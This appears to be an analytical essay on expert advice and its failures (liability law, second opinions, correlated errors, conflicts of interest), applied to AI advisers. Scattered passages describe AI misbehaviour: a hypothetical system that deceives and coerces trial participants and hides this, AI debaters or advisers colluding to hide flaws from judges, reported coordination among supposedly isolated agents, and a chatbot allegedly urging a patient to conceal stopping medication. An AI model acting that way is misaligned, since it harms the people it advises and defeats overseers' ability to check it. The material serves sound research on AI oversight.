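The reviewers were doctors working from written records, and they may have misjudged some cases. There were also very few claims, so the 1.5% is imprecise. But even if the true rate were several times higher, most negligent injuries would still not lead to a claim. This is probably because patients cannot tell negligence from bad luck, which would also explain why many sued when the reviewers saw no negligence.

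### Whether the threat of lawsuits improves care

Doctors who fear lawsuits may order tests and treatments mainly to protect themselves, a practice known as *defensive medicine*. *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (Kessler and McClellan, 1996) examined all elderly patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme, who were treated for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. State reforms that made doctors less liable, for instance by capping damages, reduced spending by 5–9% without substantially affecting deaths or complications.

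Active-duty soldiers in the American military could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their families could, and so could anyone treated at a civilian hospital. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) compared these groups and also studied the closure of hospitals on military bases, which moved patients into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. They found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital patients by 5%, with no measurable harm to them. Much of the difference came from fewer diagnostic tests, according to the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*.

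If fear of lawsuits were the main reason these doctors were careful, patients should have done visibly worse when the threat of being sued was reduced. But neither study shows what would happen if nobody could sue. The state reforms only limited lawsuits. Military doctors also treated soldiers' families, who could sue, and may have treated soldiers the same way out of habit.

NBER's *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* attributes much of the system's poor performance to insurance. When a doctor is careless, the doctor's insurer usually pays the damages, and when a doctor orders extra tests out of caution, the patients' health insurers pay for them.

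### Harms too large to pay for

A court can order a firm with $10,000 to pay $1,000,000, but it cannot collect the full amount. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay *judgment-proof*. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell worked out how this affects the precautions a firm takes.

Suppose a $50 precaution cuts the chance of a $1,000,000 harm from 0.001 to 0.0001. The expected harm falls from $1,000 to $100. A firm that would have to pay in full saves $900 on average, so it takes the precaution. A firm with assets of $10,000 can lose no more than that, so its expected payment falls only from $10 to $1, and it will not spend $50 to save $9.

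If the firm's assets, A, are less than the full $1,000,000, the precaution saves it 0.0009 × A. The firm will therefore take the precaution only if it has at least $55,556 in assets.

That calculation assumes *strict liability*, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care pays nothing, so the precaution saves it 0.001 × A, and assets of $50,000 are enough. Shavell shows that negligence has this advantage in general. But a firm with only $10,000 will skip the precaution under either rule.

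Limited assets also encourage firms to take on activities that are too dangerous. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would bear so little of the loss.

Such firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A firm with $30,000 that insures itself for $100,000 spends 70% of its premium covering losses it would never have had to pay. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers, but the effect depends on whether the insurer can observe the firm's precautions. Shavell (2005) reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. In the $50 precaution example, a fair premium for full cover is $1,000 without the precaution and $100 with it, so the firm spends $50 to save $900 if the insurer can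 check. An insurer that cannot check has to charge the same either way, which gives the firm even less reason to be careful than when its own $10,000 was at stake.

Governments can instead require a minimum level of assets, though this also excludes firms that could pay for the *expected* harm. They can also make parent companies liable, threaten managers with prison, or regulate safety directly, but regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the danger.

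### Suing over an AI system's advice

Nobody can sue an AI system today, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing, though some writers propose giving such systems their own assets. A claimant must instead seek damages from the developer or from a *deployer*, such as a hospital that uses the system. The threat of damages can make a developer test more thoroughly or delay a release, but it does not directly affect the system's goals.

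When a chatbot gives worse advice than a doctor would, courts can apply the standard of competent peers. On 27 October 2026, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death, according to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule that took her off her anti-seizure drug in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Her neurologist said he would not have recommended stopping the drug. A court can understand that evidence without knowing how the model works, although the parents would still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice caused her death.

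If the system were better than any doctor, doctors called to testify would have the same trouble judging its advice as doctors marking its examination answers, and might condemn advice that was better than their own. A hospital that feared their testimony might allow only conventional recommendations, and its patients would lose the benefit of the better advice. Another AI system could assess the advice for the court instead, but the jury would need some reason to trust it.

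A court could judge the developer's conduct rather than the advice. Engineers from other companies could explain how a careful developer tests a system, but a court can find that the industry's usual practice is not careful enough. In 1932, an American appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply them. That company could have bought radios, but if nobody yet has a reliable way to find out an AI system's goals, a court cannot fault a developer for failing to use one. It could only ask whether releasing the system at all was reasonable.

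The Wan family's lawyers use OpenAI's own published rulebook as a standard, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. They point out that users cannot override its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but that its guidance against regulated medical advice has lower authority. They argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and should have built one for prescriptions. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model.

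Under strict liability, a court would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done. It would still have to decide whether the advice caused the harm, since a patient who follows excellent advice may die anyway. If developers had to pay for every such death, they would have a reason to make their systems turn away the sickest patients, as some heart surgeons did when states published the death rates of surgeons' patients.

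### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes before they happen. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat developing advanced AI like blasting with dynamite, for which people are strictly liable even if they take reasonable precautions. But he recognises that strict liability fails for the largest harms. If an AI system killed a million people, the compensation would bankrupt its developer, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the toll might be two million.

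*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) suggests that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. For example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from the company. The drug harms 100 participants, at $100,000 per person.

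Compensation would be $10 million. But a system willing to do this might have waited for a chance to do something much worse. Suppose the jury decides that using it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million.

Unlike most lawsuits, one over a system that deceived the company would produce evidence about the system's goals, because the deception would reveal something about them. But that evidence would come only after the system had harmed people, and only if somebody discovered the deception.

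The award would also be too small if near misses rarely reached a court. If only one such system in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay about $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. Multiplying the award by ten would correct this in theory, but a $20 billion award might bankrupt the developer, which is again the problem Shavell described. Weil concedes that his scheme works badly if near misses are unlikely. A system that behaved well until it could seize something valuable might produce no near misses.

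A participant in the online discussion *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* raised a related worry, that developers would learn to prevent the small harms that bring lawsuits without making a catastrophe much less likely. Weil agreed that this could happen, and answered that punitive damages should depend heavily on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That seems like the right principle, but a jury would find it hard to apply.

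Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. If they put it at 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the punitive damages would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and nobody could show which figure was correct. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and have to make them before anyone has seen the system fail.

American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil's example requires an award of 200 times the compensation. He thinks state courts or legislatures could remove the malice requirement, but a legislature cannot override a constitutional limit.

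Weil is responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. They worry that court-made law develops too slowly, that strict liability could discourage useful innovation, and that some developers will ignore the risk of being sued. Weil answers that legislatures could set the rules in advance. He also thinks that strict liability would push developers to invent new safety measures, whereas a negligence rule requires them only to use established ones.

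To deal with developers who underestimate the danger, he proposes compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a system unless an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

This would bring in a more cautious decision-maker, but Shavell's condition still applies. Insurers can check whether a factory has sprinklers, but they cannot easily check whether an AI system would betray its users, and they have no history of similar catastrophes from which to calculate a premium. No insurer could pay $1 trillion, so insurers would also be judgment-proof in the worst cases.

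### The law in December 2026

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product causes harm, even if the manufacturer was not negligent. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products put on the market after that date.

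The directive also helps claimants who cannot examine how the product works. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. But the directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, not purely financial losses, so a company could not use it to sue over bad advice about a merger. A manufacturer can also generally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. A developer whose system turned out to have dangerous goals might well use this defence.

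In 2022 the European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove negligence in cases involving AI. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. Each country's law therefore still governs negligence claims.

American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. They have usually treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), so it is unclear whether strict product liability applies. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed Megan Garcia to sue over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been using Character.AI's companion chatbots. The judge was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech, according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death,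 US judge rejects arguments* (2025). She also let Garcia's product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

OpenAI disputes the same point in lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told the court in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). In late November it was still asking the court to dismiss the claims.

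In lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, the dispute is about OpenAI's legal duty. California's courts have held since 1976 that psychotherapists must act to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues it should not be held to that standard. In the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025, OpenAI disputes causation, blaming his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

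State governments have mostly taken a different approach. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it had claimed its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A state can prove that a company misled the public without establishing what advice a competent expert would have given.

Other plaintiffs want courts to act before a catastrophe. In September, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside supervision. The court had not ruled when Știrile ProTV's *Marile companii de IA, date în judecată* reported on the case. In November, four advocacy groups asked a California court for an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents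 in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police. An injunction does not depend on whether a developer could pay for the harm. But a judge would have to decide how dangerous a future system might be without evidence of how it had failed, which Weil's jury would have.

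## Second opinions and opposing experts

A second opinion can stop a patient from following bad advice, while a court usually compensates her after the advice has hurt her. Since 2016, German patients have had a right to a free second opinion before certain operations, such as spinal surgery. Some Swiss insurers give discounts of 10–15% to customers who promise to get a second opinion, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer. The second surgeon may notice that the first was wrong. The first may also be more honest if he knows the patient could ask someone else.

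### Why second opinions cannot make every expert honest

The economist Asher Wolinsky (1993), in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*, found that this deterrent, clients shopping around, is more likely to keep experts honest when a further diagnosis is cheap, and that reputation is more likely to do so when one is expensive. But the threat of a second opinion cannot make every expert honest. If clients expected honest advice, they would not pay to check it, and then any expert could lie safely, as Liu and Moriya (2025) explain in *Search in Credence Goods Markets*.

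Suppose half the drivers with a leaking radiator need a new radiator, and the rest need only a gasket. A mechanic who fits a gasket earns 60 if he bills for a gasket and 100 if he bills for a radiator. The lie costs the driver an extra 40. Going to a second mechanic costs her 6, and mechanics can't tell whether she has already seen someone else.

If mechanics lie to a quarter of the drivers who need only a gasket, a driver who is told she needs a radiator has a 20% chance of having heard a lie. If she has, a second mechanic would tell her the truth 75% of the time. A second visit is therefore worth 0.2 × 0.75 × 40 = 6 on average, which is what it costs, so drivers are indifferent between making it and accepting the first diagnosis. If about 44% of drivers who are told they need a radiator go to a second mechanic and accept whatever he says, drivers will accept 60% of mechanics' lies. A lie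 then earns 60 on average, the same as the truth, and neither side has a reason to change.

With the same numbers, the market could also settle with mechanics lying to 60% of these drivers, or to all of them. If mechanics lie to all of them, a second opinion is worthless, because the second mechanic will lie too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe the same three outcomes in a 2005 model by Sülzle and Wambach. In this example, a second visit is never worth more than about 6.9, so if it cost 7, drivers would never make one and every mechanic would lie.

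Clients may check an expert's honesty by accident while looking for one who suits them better. Liu and Moriya show that this can keep every expert honest if searching is easy and lying is not too profitable. They also find that websites matching clients with more suitable experts can make those experts less honest, because satisfied clients stop looking. People who are very happy with an AI adviser may likewise stop consulting others.

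Wolinsky's model leaves out undertreatment. Xu, Lim and colleagues add it in *Doing Less for More* (2025) and find that a dishonest mechanic may sell a cheap repair that he knows will fail. The driver accepts because it is cheap. When the car breaks down again, she goes back to him because that is less trouble than finding someone else, and he sells her the expensive repair as well.

### How shopping around can make experts careless

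An expert may also give bad advice because he hasn't looked properly. *Second Opinions and Price Competition* (Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, 2003) models an expert who gains nothing by lying about what he finds, but finding it takes work that the client cannot see. There are so many possible treatments that a guess is never right. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that clients in this model look for two experts who recommend the same treatment, because two guesses would never match. Here too, some experts must be careless in equilibrium, since nobody would pay for a second opinion if every expert were careful.

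Second opinions therefore encourage effort, but clients who seek them also compare prices, which can discourage effort. Suppose a careful diagnosis takes an expert time worth 10, and he makes a profit of 30 on the treatment. If half the clients he diagnoses correctly buy the treatment from him, a careful diagnosis earns him 15 on average, which is more than his time is worth. If competition cuts the profit to 15, it earns him only 7.50, and he would do better to guess. The same happens if his profit stays at 30 but three-quarters of those clients buy the treatment elsewhere. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky conclude that controls on price competition would leave people better off overall.

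An expert who fears losing the sale may also want to keep the client ignorant. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a 2009 model in which clients can take an expert's diagnosis to a discounter, who sells treatments cheaply without giving advice. Some experts respond by recommending a cheap treatment that won't work, so that clients can't rely on the diagnosis when they shop elsewhere.

### Experiments with second opinions

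Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, set up laboratory markets in which experts earned more from the expensive treatment. Experts overtreated significantly less when clients could pay for a second opinion. Making second opinions cheaper led clients to buy significantly more of them but did not reduce overtreatment any further. Clients and experts together gained only when second opinions were cheap, because otherwise the cost of the extra visits used up the savings.

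Second opinions have had less effect in real markets. When the undercover patient in the Swiss dental experiment said he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give free advice, 27% of dentists recommended needless treatment, which was not statistically different from the 29% who did so when he didn't mention the website.

Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, sent undercover customers to 103 German computer repair shops. Each customer brought a computer that would not start because its memory was broken. Some said another shop had already found a hardware problem, and some of these added that the other shop had called the computer irreparable. About three-quarters of the shops fixed the computer, whether or not the customer mentioned another shop. But successful repairs cost an average of €228 when the customer mentioned another shop,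 compared with €189 otherwise. The price was highest, at €242, when the customer said the other shop had called the computer irreparable.

Bindra and colleagues suggest that the shops may have expected a customer on his second visit to accept whatever they said. Drivers in the example of the mechanics also accept the second diagnosis, and they deter dishonest mechanics only because a mechanic can't tell a first visit from a second. The shops may also have concluded that a customer who repeated a wrong diagnosis knew little about computers. Under either explanation, a client is probably better off not telling the second expert about the first.

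### How often a second doctor disagrees

In *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017), Monica Van Such and colleagues compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after their doctors or nurses referred them to the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital. The final diagnosis was the same for 12%, more precise for 66% and distinctly different for 21%, according to HealthDay's *Second opinion yields different diagnosis for 1 in 5 patients*.

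These figures cover only patients who had been referred to specialists, often because their problem was puzzling, so they do not mean that one diagnosis in five is wrong overall. A patient with an obvious ear infection would not have been included. According to the Mayo Clinic, the sample consisted of every patient referred by a nurse practitioner or physician assistant over two years, plus an equal number chosen at random from those referred by doctors.

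Patients who seek second opinions themselves are a different group, but they are also not a random sample. The review *Patient-initiated second medical consultations* reports that the second doctor confirmed the diagnosis in 50–57% of cases and changed it in 13–15%. A changed diagnosis in these studies shows that the two doctors disagreed, but the second doctor was not always right.

### What agreement is worth

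*Correlated errors* are errors that two advisers tend to make on the same cases. Suppose two experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. More generally, if each has an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

The correlation between two experts' mistakes is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. If each expert is wrong in 10% of cases and the correlation is 0.5, both are wrong in 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases.

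The table compares these pairs with a third pair, in which the second expert is wrong twice as often as the first but their mistakes are independent.

| | Both wrong 10% of the time, independent | Both wrong 10% of the time, correlation 0.5 | Wrong 10% and 20% of the time, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% | 72% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% | 2% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9% | 26% |
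| Chance they are wrong if they agree | 1.2% | 6.0% | 2.7% |

Agreement between the correlated experts reduces the chance of error the least, from 10% to 6%, whereas agreement between independent experts reduces it to 1.2%. The correlated experts may still seem the most reassuring because they agree most often. Even the less skilled expert gives a more useful second opinion than a correlated one, as long as his mistakes are independent of the first expert's. He also disagrees with the first expert more often, which leaves a client who cannot judge the subject to choose between them.

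Asking more experts doesn't correct an error they all share. If every doctor follows a textbook that is wrong about 5% of cases, a patient with one of those cases would get the wrong answer even after consulting a hundred doctors.

### Language models make the same mistakes

Someone who doubts one chatbot's answer can ask another in seconds, often for free. How much she learns depends on how similar their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

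Among 71 models tested on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, usually with ten options, pairs from a group of 349 models matched 42.3% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7% for random choices. Some of the agreement beyond chance may come from the questions, since a well-designed wrong answer can mislead people as well as models.

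These percentages are not correlations, so they cannot replace ρ in the formula. They do show that two models can agree on a wrong answer far more often than chance would suggest, even when there are many possible wrong answers. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's clients could trust a match because two careless experts would never make the same guess, but clients of language models can't assume this.

Choosing models from different companies helps a little. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that answers from models made by the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often in the larger set of models and 2.2 points more often in the smaller. More accurate models had more similar errors even when they came from different companies. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both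 got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A client who consulted both would have gained little from the second opinion.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. Their score, called CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were equally accurate but made their mistakes independently:

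CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The correlated experts in the table agree in 91% of cases, and independent experts with the same accuracy would agree in 82%. Their CAPA is therefore 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, which equals the correlation between their errors. The two measures differ when a question has more than two options, because CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

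Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Part of this was deserved, because the models most similar to a good judge were often more accurate. But every judge still favoured similar models after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

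Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also underrated more accurate models, whose correct answers they did not recognise. A weaker AI system would have the same trouble checking a superhuman one.

Both studies tested models that are now old, and compared their mistakes mainly on multiple-choice questions. Current models' mistakes may be more strongly or more weakly correlated. Researchers can measure this correlation on questions with known answers, but people would most want a second opinion from a superhuman system on questions that no human can answer, where nobody would know how often two systems were wrong together.

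### Opposing experts in court

In many trials, each side hires its own expert, who has a reason to look for mistakes in what the other says. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that a judge can sometimes reach the right decision by listening to two biased parties, even if she doesn't know what to ask. If she can check each fact once someone points it out, and one side always gains by revealing what the other has hidden, the important facts will come out.

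Jurors often cannot check expert evidence, such as whether a doctor has read a scan correctly. Each side also chooses its own experts. Suppose only 5% of engineers would say that a badly built bridge was sound. A lawyer who asks 20 engineers has a 64% chance of finding at least one who will say so, and the jury may never hear about the others.

Experts may also favour the side that hires them. In a 2013 study, the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. The researchers told some that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. Opposing experts in a trial may therefore disagree partly because of who hired them.

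### Debate between AI systems

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar contest between AI systems to help people supervise systems that know more than they do.

1. A person asks a question, and two AI systems, which may be copies of the same model, give different answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, in which they defend their own answer or attack the other's.
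3. After a fixed number of turns, a human judge decides which system has given her the most true and useful information.
4. The developer rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so that both learn to win debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller can settle that point by checking how long the service takes, without comparing everything about the two places.

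A critic can narrow down a long argument in the same way. Suppose one system defends a calculation with 1,024 steps, and a second system, the critic, has found an error in one of them. The critic identifies which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, the judge only has to check the one step that is left.

The proposal depends on the assumption that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. If so, a system does best by telling the truth, because its opponent would expose a lie. The judge does not need to know either system's broader goals, as long as both are trying to win.

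But a critic can expose only the errors it can find. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described *obfuscated arguments*, long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate. An honest system may detect that the conclusion is false without being able to identify which of a hundred plausible steps is wrong. If it challenges one at random, it will usually pick a sound step and the challenge will fail. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules in 2025, under which one system breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest system can win under these rules without much more computing power than its opponent, but only for arguments whose conclusions would not change because of tiny errors in those estimates.

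### Experiments with weaker judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Debaters trained to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which is encouraging because a more capable system would presumably be more persuasive too. But the debaters could quote the story and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, while few patients could check their surgeon's claims so easily.

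Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and logic. Judges did better after a debate than after listening to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. They also did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters could read a text that the judges could not, but the results were mixed when both had the same information and differed only in ability. The second situation is closer to what people would face with a superhuman AI, which might see the same scan as a doctor and understand it better.

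In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed claims about subjects such as COVID-19, on which judges already had opinions. Judges were about 10% more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. The same year, Joshua Engels and colleagues used games between language models to estimate how well oversight would work as the gap in ability grew. On the Elo scale used for chess, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games in eleven. Engels and colleagues estimated that oversight through debate would succeed about 52% of the time if the stronger system had a lead of that size, and less often if the lead were larger.

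### Advisers who agree on purpose

Two advisers might both approve a bad plan because they sincerely make the same mistake, or because they both know the plan is bad and keep quiet about it. The second case is *collusion*. Researchers can detect shared errors by asking questions with known answers, but colluding advisers could answer all of those correctly. They might also appear unusually independent in tests like those of Kim and colleagues, and still collude on the one plan that mattered to them.

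In August 2026, METR reported that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had acted together. So supposed isolation does not guarantee that AI systems will act independently. Copies of the same system might coordinate even without communicating, if each can predict what the others will do from what it would do itself.

Collusion among people is fragile because one person can expose it. If ten advisers each have a 10% chance of reporting a bad plan and decide independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one reports it. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 10%.

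Only one system can win a debate, so the debate gives the two opposite interests. But if both have a more important goal outside the debate, such as gaining control of a company's accounts, they may do better by hiding a flaw from the judge than by pointing it out. Developers could offer a reward for reporting real flaws, but it would have to outweigh whatever the system gained by keeping quiet. As with equal markups, nobody could set the reward with confidence without knowing the system's goals.

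To be independent, two AI advisers should come from different developers and learn from different data. Using different developers is easy but does little alone, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest. Using different data is harder, because most developers train their models on much of the same internet text. The advisers should also have different objectives and gain nothing by agreeing. A client can at least avoid showing the second adviser what the first one said, and a developer can avoid rewarding a reviewing system for approving another system's work.

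If these conditions held, agreement between two systems would be some evidence about their goals as well as their accuracy. Two systems with different hidden aims would usually have reason to mislead a client in different ways, so if both recommended the same plan, either would be less likely to be misleading her. The exception would be a plan that put more money or computing power under AI control, because that might suit both systems whatever their aims.

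## Pay, conflicts of interest and duties of loyalty

A woman in labour has no time for a second opinion. If her obstetrician recommends a caesarean, she will probably agree. Under many American insurance plans, the obstetrician earns more by operating. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) cites estimates of $380 to $500 for the difference, and notes that a caesarean takes less time on average than a vaginal birth. The obstetrician has a *conflict of interest*, meaning she could gain by serving her patient badly.

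Every common way of paying experts creates some temptation. *Fee for service*, a payment for each treatment, rewards doctors for treating too much. *Capitation*, a fixed sum per patient regardless of how much care they need, rewards doctors for treating too little and for avoiding the sickest people. A salary avoids these incentives but doesn't reward hard work.

A *contingency fee* gives the expert a share of what the client wins, but it only partly aligns their interests because the expert bears the whole cost of the work. Suppose a lawyer keeps a third of any award. The other side offers $90,000 to settle, and a trial would bring in $120,000 on average but take $20,000 worth of the lawyer's time. The client would get $60,000 from the settlement and $80,000 from a trial. The lawyer would get $30,000 from the settlement but only $20,000 from a trial, after subtracting the value of the extra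 time. The lawyer therefore has a reason to recommend settling. A lawyer who charged by the hour would have a reason to recommend the trial even if it were a waste of the client's money.

### Doctors as patients

Johnson and Rehavi tested whether obstetricians treat patients differently when those patients can judge the advice. They compared mothers who were doctors with other mothers from educated families. In California, the mothers who were doctors were 2.14 percentage points (7%) less likely to have a caesarean, after allowing for age, health and other differences. In Texas, the gap was 2.79 points (8.5%).

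The gap in caesarean rates probably isn't just because doctors dislike surgery more than other people do. In California, the whole gap came from women who had already tried to give birth vaginally, so it did not reflect a preference for booking a caesarean in advance. In Texas, most of the gap remained among patients of the same obstetrician. The gap was also about 4 points for mothers whose own specialty was relevant to childbirth, compared with about 1 point for other doctors.

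Some Californian hospitals belong to an insurer that pays 95% of its doctors a salary and offers bonuses to medical groups that stay under budget. A caesarean costs these hospitals money instead of earning it. The caesarean rate for mothers who were not doctors was almost 5 percentage points lower there than at other hospitals, while the rate for mothers who were doctors was about the same at both. Patients choose their insurer, so the hospitals may have had different kinds of patients, but it is hard to see why that would affect only the mothers who were not doctors.

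The lower caesarean rate was not clearly better for these mothers, who had serious tears and heavy bleeding more often than similar mothers elsewhere, although some women might accept those risks to avoid major surgery. Outside the insurer's hospitals, mothers who were doctors had fewer caesareans, infections and serious tears than other mothers, which suggests that obstetricians were operating on the others too often.

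These doctors' medical knowledge seems to have protected them from the effects of their obstetricians' pay. Nobody taking advice from a superhuman AI would have that protection, because everyone would know less than the AI.

### How strongly money affects treatment

*Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1996) examines what obstetricians did when they lost business. The American fertility rate fell by 13.5% between 1970 and 1982. Caesarean rates rose most in the states where fertility fell most, as one would expect if obstetricians were making up for lost income. Johnson and Rehavi summarise the effect as an increase of one percentage point for every 5% fall in obstetricians' incomes.

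Falling fertility may also change what mothers want. In Taiwan between 1996 and 2004, it was associated with more caesareans at the mother's request, but not with more medically indicated ones. Gruber and Owings' explanation could still hold for the United States, where the payment system was different.

Gruber later studied fees directly with John Kim and Dina Mayzlin. They found that caesarean rates rose by 3.9% for each extra $100 that Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for poorer Americans, paid for the operation, according to NBER's *Lower Medicaid Fees Lead to Fewer Cesarean Births*. A replication, *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Delivery*, attributed much of this to trends that happened to coincide with the fees, and found a much smaller effect: about one percentage point for each $1,000.

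NBER notes that studies of Medicare, the scheme for older Americans, found that doctors treated patients more intensively after fee cuts, to make up the lost income. Medicaid patients provide a smaller part of most doctors' earnings, so a doctor whose Medicaid fee falls has less income to replace and less reason to operate. To predict whether a fee change will lead a doctor to treat patients more or less intensively, an insurer needs to know not only that she wants money but also how much of her income is at stake.

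### Estate agents selling their own houses

An estate agent who earns a percentage of the price gains when the house sells for more, but can still do better by persuading the seller to accept the first reasonable offer. If the agent personally keeps 1.5%, an extra $10,000 for the house brings him only $150, and he may have to spend two more weekends showing people round to get it.

A real estate agent keeps nearly all of an extra $10,000 in the sale price when he sells his own house, but only a small share of it when he sells a client's. *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) found that agents' own houses sold for 3.7% more than comparable houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is about $11,000. Part of the gap could come from features missing from the data, such as better upkeep, but that would not easily explain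 why the gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients.

### Separating the diagnosis from the sale

A government can also stop the person who recommends a treatment from selling it. In many countries, doctors prescribe drugs and pharmacists sell them. Taiwan began separating the two roles in 1997. Clinics without a pharmacist then prescribed less, but others hired their own pharmacist and kept the profits from selling drugs.

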